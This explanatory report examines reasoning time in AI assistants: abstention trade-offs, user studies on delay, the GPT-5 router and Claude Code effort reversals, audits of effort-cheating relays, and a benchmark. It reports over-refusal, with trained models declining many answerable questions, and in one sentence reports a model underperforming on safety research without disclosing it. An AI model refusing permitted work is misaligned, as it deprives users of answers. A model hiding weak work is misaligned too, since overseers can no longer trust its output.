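| Declines and suggests calling the vet | 902 |

Thinking longer is the worst choice because it adds delay without changing the chance of an error. Asking is the best, and it remains better than declining if the chance that the owner knows the dog's weight is above about 4 percent. The assistant could also say that the dose is five milligrams per kilogram and let the owner multiply. That saves an exchange, but an owner who weighs the dog in pounds might give more than twice the right amount.

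Declining is better than asking when the user doesn't have the missing fact either. If a user asks what a stranger in a photograph had for breakfast, for example, a follow-up question won't help. A refusal is more useful if it explains what is missing, since the user may then find it elsewhere.

When an error would do little harm, the assistant can make an assumption and say so. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that people asked "Who is the prime minister?" might name their own country's. If the assistant names the country along with the person, a user who meant another country will notice at once, and everyone else avoids an unnecessary question. This differs from inventing a dog's weight because the user can see the assumption and correct it before it does any damage.

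AbstentionBench can't show whether a model has learned to choose among these replies, because it counts asking and declining as the same. Some researchers train the choice directly. *EARS* describes a 2025 method, Learning to Clarify, that teaches models when to ask a question instead of guessing what the user meant.

### The risk of refusing too much

Critics of cautious models can point to Chow's own analysis. A refusal may prevent an error or withhold a right answer, and the more cautious a system becomes, the more right answers it withholds for each error it prevents. Among answers just below a 75 percent confidence threshold, about three in four would have been right. Users may reasonably stop asking if the assistant keeps refusing questions it could have answered.

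The evidence from answerable questions is mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues found that when models did abstain, they were usually right to. A system prompt describing when to abstain made models abstain more often without making them much less accurate about when to do so. The intervention by Liu and colleagues lowered R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy on solvable problems only from 62.0 to 60.9 percent.

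That method did worse when Tsvilodub and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B with a prompt that already told the model to stop if information was missing. The trained model declined a third of the answerable questions and was no better than the original at abstaining when it should. The SURE version declined 18.4 percent of the answerable questions. The researchers don't report how often the original model declined answerable questions, so it isn't clear how many of those refusals the training caused.

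Another of their results suggests that longer training may have harmed the model. After 20 of its 200 training steps, the SURE version of Qwen3-4B correctly answered 95.4 percent of a set of grade-school math problems and declined 76.6 percent of the unanswerable ones. The finished model scored 76.2 and 72.6 percent. The drop is so large that the two sets of figures could also come from different tests.

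The more often users ask unanswerable questions, the more needless refusals are acceptable. The table of training rewards gives a rough guide, assuming a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. Correctness training raised justified refusals by 16 percentage points and lowered right answers by 3. If those lost answers became refusals and nothing else changed, the training is worthwhile once about 6 percent of questions are unanswerable. For the version with a length penalty, that threshold is about 15 percent. SURE lost no accuracy in that comparison, so it would help however small the share of unanswerable questions.

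A model's refusals can look much more accurate in a test than in ordinary use. If 50 of every 1,000 questions are unanswerable, a model that declines 18.4 percent of the rest will refuse about 175 answerable questions. Even if it also declines all 50 unanswerable ones, more than three-quarters of its refusals will be of answerable questions. Some of those refusals will still be right under Chow's rule, because the model would have got the answer wrong.

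A fair test therefore has to count both kinds of mistake. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) asks each multiple-choice question twice, once with the right answer among the options and once without it, and lets the model abstain both times. A model that abstains when the right answer is there is too cautious, and one that picks an option when the right answer is missing isn't cautious enough. If a model abstains equally often in both versions, it has learned only to refuse, and more caution wouldn't help its users.

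## What people do when answers take longer

The calculations so far have treated waiting as lost time, counting each second in full for a user who does nothing else. Real users may mind a delay more or less than that, or may even take it as a sign of care. Since the 1960s, researchers have studied how people react to slow computers, and several groups have recently studied how they react to delays from assistants built on language models.

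*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) starts from three rules of thumb from older work. A response within about 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, one within about a second doesn't interrupt the user's train of thought, and after about ten seconds attention drifts. Robert Miller's 1968 analysis of dialogue with computers added that a pause of around four seconds can already interrupt the user's thinking. Generating 3,000 reasoning tokens can take 43 seconds, more than four times the longest of these limits. But the rules come from systems such as file managers and databases, where a longer wait did not suggest a more considered result.

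### A pause before the first word

Tan and colleagues studied 240 American adults who regularly used AI assistants. Each person did three tasks with a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The tasks were either all creative, such as writing a slogan, or all advisory, such as weighing a promotion against a new job offer. The researchers assigned each person a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every reply, then showed the text at the same pace for everyone.

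Participants then rated the answers on seven qualities, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating for thoughtfulness was 5.76 among those who waited 2 seconds, 6.09 at 9 seconds and 6.11 at 20. The 2-second group also rated the answers less useful than the 9-second group did, 6.19 against 6.44. The delay had no reliable effect on the other five ratings, including trust. The differences are small, and all the scores are high. With seven ratings to compare, one or two may also differ by chance. After a strict correction for this, the thoughtfulness result is borderline and the usefulness result is not statistically significant.

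The delay made no detectable difference to what people did. They sent about as many prompts with a 20-second delay as with a 2-second one, and copied answers or started new chats about as often. The kind of task mattered more, and people sent an average of 6.2 prompts for creative work and 5.1 for advice.

In the 2-second group, 27 percent noticed a delay, compared with 82 percent in the 20-second group. Of the 140 people who noticed one, about 45 percent said it made little or no difference, and 31 percent took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Another 14 percent suspected a technical problem, including one who wrote that the wait "made me question if my internet cut off". Twelve said they changed how they prompted, for example by putting more into each message. Only five described using the time to plan their next question or reread the instructions. Most of the others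 may have just waited, like the idle user in the earlier examples.

The screen showed only a pulsing cursor during the delay, so the idea of thinking came from the participants themselves. Commercial assistants often suggest this idea to users. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people who saw a chatbot's thinking on screen also took the time as a sign of effort, but the kind of effort they perceived depended on the display. When the thinking was emotionally supportive, they felt that the chatbot was pausing to understand their needs. When it emphasized expertise, they described a more mechanical process and reported more trust in the suggestions that followed.

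### Silence in a spoken conversation

People seem to be less patient when they are talking. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people wearing virtual-reality headsets spoke with nine characters, including a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist. Each character replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds, and the researchers rotated the delays so that no character was always slow.

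Afterward, 57 percent of participants chose one of the fastest characters as their favorite, and 61 percent chose one of the slowest as their least favorite. If speed had made no difference, both figures would have been about a third. When nothing filled the silence, participants found the slowest characters less engaging and less competent than the fastest ones, and were less willing to talk to them again.

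In some conversations, the character filled the pause by touching its chin and saying something like "Hmm, let's see..." When it did this at the two longer delays, people felt that it had responded sooner, but they didn't rate it reliably higher in other ways. A spinning icon with a processing sound had no reliable effect on any rating.

Maslych and colleagues recommend keeping delays under four seconds. They compared only three delays, so they can't show exactly when people lose patience, but their figure agrees with Miller's and with earlier research on human conversation, which found that a reply begins to feel unnatural after two seconds and that a silence of more than four can disrupt the flow. At 69 tokens a second, four seconds allows about 276 reasoning tokens. A voice assistant also needs some of that time to transcribe the question and produce speech, so it has much less time to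 think than an assistant that replies in text.

### The same words, streamed or shown at once

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzed the public records of compar:IA, a site run by the French Ministry of Culture. A visitor types a question of their own choosing, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor can vote for the better answer or call it a tie. The site's designers expected faster answers to have an advantage regardless of their content.

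In March 2026, compar:IA began storing answers to save money. When a visitor opened with a prompt that a model had recently answered for someone else, the server chose at random whether to request a new answer or reuse a stored one. New answers appeared on screen as the model wrote them, taking a median of 4.3 seconds. The site was supposed to show stored answers gradually too, but a bug shortened the pauses, so the median stored answer was complete in 0.3 seconds. Because the choice was random, Chen and colleagues could measure the effect of delivery speed.

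When a visitor picked a winner between a stored answer and a new one, the stored answer won only 22 percent of the time. Among answers to the same prompt, appearing all at once lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points. Chen and colleagues also found 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. With the same wording, these texts won 57 percent of their votes when they appeared gradually and 29 percent when they appeared at once.

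When voters labeled their choices, they were less likely to call an answer complete if it had appeared all at once, and more likely to call it superficial or incorrect. The contrast with a neighboring answer that was still streaming explains only part of this. Even when neither answer was streamed, each got fewer thumbs-up than a streamed answer did.

This is strong evidence that presentation affects people's judgment, but it doesn't mean they judge quick answers more harshly in general. Assistants normally stream direct answers too, so a user who gets one in two seconds still sees it appear gradually. The prompts were also unusual. Ten of them accounted for 62 percent of the answers the site could have reused, and many were short questions such as the capital of France. The data also can't show why streaming helped. Streamed text may be easier to follow, or it may give the impression that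 more work went into the answer.

### Using congestion to isolate the wait

The effect of a longer wait is harder to measure when the answer streams as usual. Slow answers tend to be long, to come from stronger models and to follow difficult questions. If users liked them better or worse than fast ones, any of these differences could be the reason.

Chen and colleagues got around this problem by using congestion, because a model answers everyone more slowly when its provider is busy. For each compar:IA conversation, they calculated how slow the same models had been that day for other visitors, allowing for the length of the answers. If a model is 10 percent slower than usual for everyone else on a Tuesday, someone who uses it that day will probably wait nearly 10 percent longer too, whatever they ask. Comparing busy days with quiet ones can therefore separate the effect of the wait from the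 effects of the question and the answer.

The method assumes that a model's busy days don't bring different visitors or questions, and that congestion affects people only by making them wait. The first assumption looks reasonable on compar:IA, where congested days didn't have longer prompts or more experienced visitors. The second is less certain, because the models wrote somewhat less reasoning on congested days and an overloaded server may make the whole page sluggish. Either problem could make waiting look more harmful than it is.

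Voters showed no detectable preference for slower answers. The estimated effect of doubling the wait on an answer's chance of winning ranges from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4. This rules out a large benefit from taking longer, but not a moderate penalty. Evaluations of assistants based on votes also miss the effect of any delay that slows both answers equally.

Waiting did affect whether people carried on. The typical visitor waited 26 seconds for both answers, and 23 percent of visitors then asked a second question. Doubling the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 points. Most of the loss came from unusually slow conversations:

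| Conversations, from fastest to slowest for their length and model | Typical wait | Follow-up questions, compared with the fastest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| First eight tenths | 10 to 40 seconds | Within half a point |
| Ninth tenth | 55 seconds | 0.9 points lower |
| Slowest tenth | 111 seconds | 3.6 points lower |

The table uses all differences in speed, including those unrelated to congestion, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the congestion estimate. That estimate is similar in size but only just distinguishable from zero.

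Chen and colleagues then applied the method to WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 to 2025. The 4.4 million replies they studied took a median of 6 seconds. Messages were shorter and fewer users were American during busy hours, so they compared only models in use during the same hour. When congestion slowed a typical reply from 6 to 18 seconds, the chance that the user sent another message fell by about 1.8 percentage points, from an average of 39 percent.

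Most of that effect came from replies later in a conversation and from GPT-3.5, the oldest of the models. Congestion had no detectable effect on first replies or on the newer models as a group. WildChat is therefore evidence that waiting has a downside in ordinary use, but weaker evidence that this is true of the models people use now.

A missing follow-up question is also ambiguous, because the user may have left over the slow response or may have needed only the first answer. Some follow-up questions exist only because the first answer was wrong, so an assistant that thought longer and made fewer mistakes might get fewer of them while serving its users better. If doubling the wait from 20 to 40 seconds corrected 12 answers in every 100, as in the earlier example, the improvement would probably be worth losing one or two follow-up questions per 100 conversations. But a company that tracked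 only how much people used its assistant would see the drop in questions without knowing that the answers had improved.

### Why people reward visible work

In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) found that people can value a service more when they see it working, even if the result is the same. In one experiment, 118 people searched for a flight on two imitation travel sites that returned identical flights and prices. One site was instant and the other took 30 or 60 seconds. For some participants, the slow site listed the airlines it was supposedly searching and showed fares as it "found" them. For the rest, it showed only a progress bar.

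| Wait | Preferred the slow site when it showed its work | Preferred the slow site when it showed only a progress bar |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 62% | 42% |
| 60 seconds | 63% | 23% |

Buell and Norton attribute the effect to something like gratitude. People who saw the work thought the site had tried harder for them, so they felt more appreciative and valued it more. The amount of work hardly seemed to matter. In another experiment, people valued a site that searched 3 sources about as highly as one that searched 36, though with 116 participants the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

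Ratings are therefore an unreliable guide to whether thinking was useful. People preferred the travel site with the animation, even though the animation didn't improve the flights. If users give high marks to an assistant that shows a "Thinking" indicator for 40 seconds, the reasoning may have corrected an error, or the users may just have liked seeing the effort. A company that trained a model on those marks could teach it to think for longer than is useful. OpenAI trained the GPT-5 router partly on which responses users preferred and partly on measured correctness, which helps guard against this.

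A poor result can reverse the effect. Buell and Norton also built an imitation dating site and varied how attractive the proposed match was. People who watched the site search for 15 seconds before seeing an unattractive match valued the service at 2.47 out of 7, compared with 3.24 when the same match appeared instantly. They could tell at a glance that they didn't like the photograph, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together can't spot a wrong answer so easily, and may still give credit for the effort.

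Developers could exploit the illusion by adding a delay in which the system does no work. Tan and colleagues suggest that makers of writing and research tools might deliberately slow their replies, but warn that this can make users think the system is more competent than it is, and that companies should be open about it. The field results give developers little reason to add such delays, since users of compar:IA showed no detectable preference for answers that took longer. Chen and colleagues also advise against adding delay to make answers seem thoughtful.

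### Why the laboratory and the field differ

Longer waits slightly improved ratings in the chat experiment, made no clear difference to votes on compar:IA and put people off in virtual reality. One likely reason for the difference is that the delays came at different points. Tan and colleagues delayed only the first word, which looks like a pause for thought. Congestion can also slow the text that follows, which looks more like a bad connection. In virtual reality, the delay was a silence from a character standing in front of the participant, which would be awkward with a person too.

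Time and visible work also seem to have separate effects. When Buell and Norton varied the wait from 10 to 60 seconds, people valued the travel site more at every wait time if it showed its work, but their ratings tended to fall as the wait grew. The field results fit this pattern, since answers did much better when people could watch them unfold, but not when they unfolded more slowly.

The difference in behavior is easier to explain. Tan and colleagues paid participants $4 to finish three tasks, so people had a reason to keep prompting however slow the assistant was, whereas visitors to compar:IA could close the page. The laboratory study also had only about 80 people at each delay, probably too few to detect a change of less than about 20 percent in the number of prompts. Even in the slowest tenth of compar:IA conversations, follow-up questions fell by only about 15 percent.

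### A choice that no study offered

In all these experiments, people who waited longer didn't get better results. Tan and colleagues held back replies from the same model, the virtual characters waited before giving an answer they already had, and the travel site returned the same flights. On compar:IA, a busy provider delayed answers without improving them. That is the right design for isolating the effect of a delay, but when an assistant reasons for longer, the user may get a better answer in return for the wait.

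None of the researchers measured whether people would wait longer for a more accurate answer if they knew how much accuracy they would gain, which is the choice in the running example. The closest evidence is that 14 percent of those who noticed a delay in the chat experiment said it was acceptable if the answer was good. They could judge the answer's quality only after waiting, and mostly from how it read.

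Researchers could ask participants to choose between a quick answer and a slow one, tell them the accuracy and waiting time of each, and vary how much money they lose for a wrong answer. The point at which people switched to the slow answer would show how many seconds they were willing to wait to avoid an error of a given size. The stopping rule depends on that ratio, which researchers can't work out from people's reactions to unexplained delays.

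## What happened when products chose for their users

Companies have already had to choose for their customers how long an assistant thinks, without being able to tell them how much accuracy the extra time would add. In August 2025, OpenAI began giving some ChatGPT users slower, reasoned answers that they hadn't asked for, and four months later it stopped doing so on its free and cheapest plans. In March 2026, Anthropic made Claude Code think less by default, then reversed the change 34 days later. Both companies said they changed back because of what users preferred.

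### The GPT-5 router

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users picked models from a long menu that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for all logged-in users, and a router began choosing the model for each message. Paying subscribers could still select the reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking.

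Complaints began within days. Some users found the routing opaque, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the router didn't always pick the most capable version of GPT-5 for the task. Others suspected OpenAI of steering expensive requests to cheaper models. Anand Chowdhary, who cofounded a company that makes sales software, said, "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." The computer scientist Jiaxuan You, whose lab studies routers, suggested that OpenAI's router might be sending parts of one question to different models, which could produce self-contradictory answers, but had no way to confirm this.

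It is hard to say how much of the anger was about questions the router misjudged. OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o, a model many people were attached to, and had sharply cut the number of reasoning requests paying customers could make. Users also found GPT-5's manner too reserved. OpenAI said the routing had been buggy and that it had fixed the bug. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, told Goldman the main problem was that GPT-5 wasn't noticeably better than GPT-4.

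Five days after launching GPT-5, OpenAI let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, it also brought back GPT-4o for paying users and allowed Plus subscribers 3,000 messages a week with GPT-5 Thinking. The company still expected most people to want Auto.

### More reasoning and fewer daily users

Shortly after the launch, Altman reported that the share of people using reasoning models had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers. Some of the Plus subscribers may have selected GPT-5 Thinking by hand, but most of the increase among free users was probably due to the router. Few people had used reasoning when they had to choose it, though the figures don't measure how many of the new users got better answers.

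On December 11, 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, a plan that costs about $5 a month. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. If the use of reasoning fell back to its earlier level, more than six in seven of the free users who had been getting it no longer did.

WIRED first reported the story, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarizes its report. A source familiar with the matter told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. This account comes from one unnamed person and doesn't include the size of the drop, but it is consistent with the field studies in which long delays made people slightly less likely to continue a conversation.

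OpenAI explained the change differently. It wrote in its release notes that the purpose was "to maximize choice", but free users could already select Thinking, so the change removed an option. The company told WIRED that, based on their feedback, free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

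OpenAI probably also wanted to save money, since reasoning costs it more per question and free users don't pay for it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argues that the company was almost certainly counting on many people not to check which model they were using. Lower costs, fewer delays and more daily users were all reasons to make the same decision, so we can't tell from the decision alone which mattered most.

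Both news sites also report that free users lost a safeguard, because the router had been sending conversations to reasoning models when users showed signs of mental distress. But OpenAI had announced in October that it would send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead, because an update had made that model just as good at handling them. So the December change probably removed less protection than the reports suggest.

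### From the router to a slider

Over the following months, OpenAI gave paying users more settings and usually made the default one think for less time.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| September 17, 2025 | Added a thinking-time setting and moved Plus users from Extended to the shorter Standard |
| December 11, 2025 | Ended automatic switching for free and Go users |
| January 10, 2026 | Shortened Standard and Light, and shortened Extended by mistake |
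| February 3, 2026 | Shortened Standard again |
| February 4, 2026 | Restored Extended |
| March 17, 2026 | Moved automatic switching into a configuration menu |
| June 10, 2026 | Renamed Standard, Extended and Heavy as Medium, High and Extra High, and dropped Light |
| August 6, 2026 | Introduced a slider for Plus and Pro users and announced a Think button for free users |

OpenAI made the January cut because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". It doesn't explain how it observed this or whether the users knew what they were giving up. For 25 days, people who had chosen Extended also got less thinking than before. The release notes first list the January changes in the entry for February 4, the day OpenAI corrected the mistake.

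For Plus and Pro users, the slider changes how long the model thinks. The same model gives both quick and reasoned answers, so moving the slider doesn't switch users to a model with a different tone. OpenAI suggests leaving it low for everyday questions and raising it for planning, research, writing, coding or decisions. Business customers still have a setting for automatic extra thinking.

### Claude Code at medium effort

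Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026 with the effort level set to high. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that some users then saw the model think for so long that the program appeared frozen. The long thinking also used up their allowances. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much less delay on most tasks and avoided the occasional very long waits. On March 4, the company made medium the default and explained why in a message inside the program.

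Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting more visible, with notices at startup, a selector for the effort level and the return of "ultrathink", a keyword for requesting more thought. But most users stayed on medium. On April 7, after more complaints, Anthropic restored high as the default. It later gave the newer Opus 4.7 a higher default, xhigh.

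The users who complained said they would rather start with more intelligence and lower the effort themselves for simple tasks. The majority's preference is less clear, because people who kept medium may have liked it, ignored the notices, or assumed that Anthropic had chosen well. If most of them keep whatever default they are given, they now do their simple tasks at high effort, which is slower and uses up their allowance sooner.

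Two other faults make the episode harder to interpret. On March 26, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming faster. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made earlier decisions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic also believes the bug used up people's allowances faster. It fixed the problem on April 10.

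The bug and the lower default overlapped for 12 days. The bug can't have caused the complaints from the first three weeks of March, but Anthropic found those complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. At first, neither its tests nor its employees' own use of the product reproduced the problems.

The other fault came after Anthropic had restored the high-effort default, so it can't have contributed to that decision. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. The company had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing, but broader tests then showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation, and it removed the instruction on April 20. This shows that Anthropic's usual tests could miss a loss of quality, which is a reason to be cautious about the earlier finding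 that medium effort was only slightly worse.

Anthropic has since promised broader tests and gradual releases for any change that might make Claude less intelligent. None of the three changes affected developers who used its models directly through the developer platform.

### Why the two cases point in different directions

OpenAI concluded that its users wanted less thinking, while Anthropic concluded that its users wanted more. Both may have been right, because their products differ in nearly everything that affects whether more thinking is worth the wait.

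| | ChatGPT, free and Go plans | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Everyday questions | Changes to software, often in many steps |
| What the company tried | More reasoning, chosen by a router | Less reasoning, through a lower default |
| Who bears the cost of extra reasoning | OpenAI | Anthropic, and users through their allowances |
| What reportedly led to the reversal | Fewer daily users, and feedback favoring standard chat | Complaints about quality |

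In the example of the 2-second and 40-second answers, the slower answer is worth waiting for only if an error would waste more than about five minutes. Many everyday questions have lower stakes. A programmer who spends an afternoon building on a faulty change loses far more time, and is also more likely to notice the error, because the software stops working. OpenAI's decision to keep the router for Plus and Pro subscribers fits this explanation if people who pay more tend to bring harder or more important work.

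The companies also relied on different evidence. OpenAI looked at the number of daily users, which falls quickly when people get impatient but may never reflect a wrong answer that nobody noticed. Anthropic heard from programmers who complained about errors, while people who enjoyed a faster Claude Code had little reason to write in. Each company might have reached the opposite conclusion if OpenAI had judged the router by the mistakes it prevented and Anthropic had judged medium effort by Claude Code's daily users.

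People may also react more strongly to losing something than to never having had it. Claude Code users had worked with high effort for a few weeks, so they could compare. Most free ChatGPT users had rarely seen a reasoned answer before the router gave them one, and they would have noticed the delay first.

### Who gains from more or less thinking

A company that charges by the token earns more when its model thinks longer, whether or not the answer improves. On a free plan or a flat subscription, the extra tokens bring in no revenue, and the company still pays for the computing. A provider may therefore have reason to encourage thinking in one product and limit it in another, even when the same model runs both.

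Customers usually notice when they get too much or too little of something, but reasoning is harder to judge because it is what economists call a *credence good*, a service whose value the buyer can't assess even after receiving it. After a car repair, for example, the driver can tell that the car runs, but not whether it needed the new part. Sun and colleagues, who ran the tests of eight models at different effort levels, apply the term to reasoning effort and recommend that providers make their charges for it verifiable.

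In the running example, suppose thinking for 40 seconds corrects 12 answers in every 100 and spoils none. Of the other 88 answers, 80 would have been right anyway and 8 are still wrong. Each user sees only one answer, so none of them can tell whether theirs was among the 12. Someone who gets the quick answer can't tell whether more thinking would have corrected it, and might blame a wrong answer on the difficulty of the question. Users also have to trust the company about how much reasoning took place, since the company hides or summarizes the reasoning text and measures its length itself.

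Defaults partly match companies' financial incentives. Most Claude models default to high effort for developers, who pay by the token, while free ChatGPT users get quick answers unless they press a button. But developers tend to have harder tasks, so a company that cared only about its users might choose the same defaults.

The two histories don't show providers simply following their financial interest either. The router increased OpenAI's costs by giving reasoning to millions of people who paid nothing for it, and Anthropic went back to the more expensive default for subscribers. Companies lose customers if their products seem stupid or slow, which limits how far they can reduce or extend thinking. That pressure is weakest where users can't see the difference, such as when a wrong answer to a factual question looks as good as a right one.

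### Auditing the effort that customers pay for

Customers could at least check that they are getting the effort level they chose. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, November 2026) describes a way to do this for *relays*, companies that resell access to other companies' models. A relay can change the effort level of a request before passing it on. It saves money by lowering the level if it charges a flat fee, and makes money by raising it if it adds a markup to every token. The model's developer processes the altered request as usual, and the customer gets no warning.

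An auditor can't rely on the reasoning token count, because the relay reports it, or on the response time, because the relay can add a delay. Comparing the relay's answers with the developer's own would be expensive, and the comparison could soon be out of date. Gemini 3 Flash's advantage at high effort over low effort on the same type of problem varied from 7 to 26 percentage points across four dates between late October and late November.

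Zhang and colleagues instead compare the relay with itself by sending it the same problem twice in random order, once at the effort level the customer pays for and once at a lower one. If the relay has secretly downgraded the higher-effort request, it handles both the same way, and either answer is equally likely to be better. If it hasn't, the answer at the higher level should be better more often. The problems are puzzles that a program can mark, such as finding a winning move in the game of Nim, and the numbers change each time so that the relay can't reuse stored answers.

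The auditor keeps score like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets a fixed fraction *f* of it on the higher level in every round. Each win multiplies the money by 1 + *f*, each loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, and ties leave it unchanged. Since the best fraction isn't known in advance, the method averages over all of them:

evidence = average over *f* from 0 to 1 of (1 + *f*)^wins × (1 − *f*)^losses

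A gambler can't expect to profit from a fair coin, however the bets are sized. The chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 for a relay that treats both requests alike is therefore at most 1 in 20, even if the auditor checks after every round. The relay passes when it reaches that score. Six straight wins give 18.1 and seven give 31.9, so a perfect record takes seven rounds. With one loss, it takes ten wins. (Zhang and colleagues also list audits of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite that passed after six rounds, which this formula doesn't allow.)

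The researchers first tested the method on their own relay. The method passed every honest service and only 3.7 percent of the downgraded ones. Adding a delay didn't help a downgraded service pass, even when, with Gemini 3 Flash, it raised the response time from 7.6 seconds to 31.6, close to the honest service's 34.1.

They then ran 89 audits on seven commercial relays. One relay passed all 20 of its audits, and each of the other six failed at least one. They classified 9 of the 20 failures as downgrades and 11 as upgrades. Some are hard to explain innocently. On one relay, Claude Sonnet 5 solved about 2 percent of the problems at the level paid for, compared with 99 percent on an honest connection. On another, Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 97 percent with reasoning supposedly switched off, when it should have solved 46 percent. One relay that raised the effort charged about five times as much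 for a low-effort request as a relay that didn't change it.

Other failures are less convincing. On one relay, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 90 percent of the problems at the paid level and 72 percent at the low level. On another, it solved 90 and 70 percent. The results are almost the same, yet the first counts as an upgrade and the second as a downgrade. The paid level did clearly better on both relays, though by less than on an honest connection. The 5 percent limit applies to the risk of passing a dishonest relay, not the risk of failing an honest one, so a failed audit is a reason to investigate rather than proof of cheating. A relay could also learn to recognize the test problems and treat only those requests honestly.

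The method works for 20 of the 27 models they tried. For six of the others, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, they couldn't find problems on which high effort reliably beat low. The seventh, Claude Fable 5.2, showed a difference on only one kind of problem, and auditing it once would have cost more than $10. On hard problems, these models reason at length even at low effort. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a customer whose request is downgraded then loses little on these tasks, though the loss could be greater in writing or analysis, which a program can't easily mark.

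None of this tests OpenAI or Anthropic themselves. The audit checks whether a higher setting still does better than a lower one, so ChatGPT's Extended setting would probably have passed in January 2026, when OpenAI had shortened it by mistake. Catching such a mistake would require a published standard for each setting and regular measurements against it. Adaptive thinking has no promised amount to check. Even a perfect audit of how much thinking was delivered would not show the customer whether it was needed.

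A model that sets its own effort can also withhold it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research and had not disclosed this.

### Leaving the choice to users

One response to the conflict of interest is to let users decide. They know better than the provider whether they are in a hurry and how a mistake would affect them, and they gain nothing from wasted tokens. Many people who objected to the GPT-5 router wanted that control back, and so did the programmers who asked for high effort.

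The usual reply is that most people can't use the control well. The Decoder argues that most users don't know ChatGPT has models with different abilities, and that those who do often can't tell which one suits their question. In a later article on the slider, the site doubts that five levels of reasoning help, since users had largely ignored the old menu of models. Altman's figures partly support this. More than 99 percent of free users went without reasoning when they had to select it. Some of them must have had questions that needed it, though many may have had only simple ones.

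Claude Code is a harder test of the same claim, because programmers are used to adjusting their tools. Most still kept the default, even though they saw notices at startup and had a selector in front of them. A control therefore mainly helps the minority who use it. The provider still chooses for everyone else, so adding a control doesn't make the default less important.

The design of the control matters too. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's thinking-time setting in 2025, each user's choice applied to all later messages until they changed it. Someone who picked Extended for a question about a contract would also wait longer for a recipe the next day. Since June 2026, paying users of the phone apps have been able to hold down the send button to choose a model for a single message.

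Users can also decide whether to keep waiting once they see how long an answer is taking. ChatGPT added an "Answer now" button that cuts the thinking short. Someone about to miss a train has a good reason to press it, though The Decoder advises anyone who wants a good answer not to. Since October 2026, GPT-6 has also been able to start answering in ChatGPT while it is still thinking or using tools, and to add more as it goes. A user in a hurry can read the first part and leave, but may miss a later correction.

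## Measuring whether the choice serves users

Neither daily use nor votes on sites where people compare two answers show whether a model thought for the right length of time. Daily use can fall even when answers improve, and the votes don't reflect delays that slow both answers. Some researchers have built more direct tests, but most score the answer and count the tokens regardless of who asked.

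### Easy questions and hard ones

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is designed to detect both overthinking and underthinking in a single test. The easy half has 1,327 general questions in 72 subject areas and 133 simple mathematics problems. One question asks for the length of a one-meter steel rod in centimeters. A language model, Llama-4-Maverick, wrote the general questions and their answers, then attempted each question eight times. The researchers kept a question only if all eight attempts matched the original answer.

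The hard half has 550 puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a maze, and 60 problems from mathematics competitions. The researchers chose kinds of task on which a small model that reasoned scored more than 10 percentage points higher than a far larger model that didn't.

For the easy half, they take every limit from 0 to 1,000 reasoning tokens, find the share of questions the model got right while staying under that limit, and average the shares. This amounts to scoring each answer as

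score = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) × (1 − *n*/1,000)

where *n* is the number of reasoning tokens, and answers that use 1,000 or more score zero. A right direct answer earns 1, and a right answer after 300 tokens earns 0.7. On the hard half, a right answer earns 1 however long the model reasons. The combined score is

2 × easy × hard / (easy + hard)

which stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't make up for failing one half by excelling at the other. The table shows some of the results from 2025, all out of 100. Newer models have since replaced most of the 33 tested.

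| Model | Easy half | Hard half | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 14.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 |

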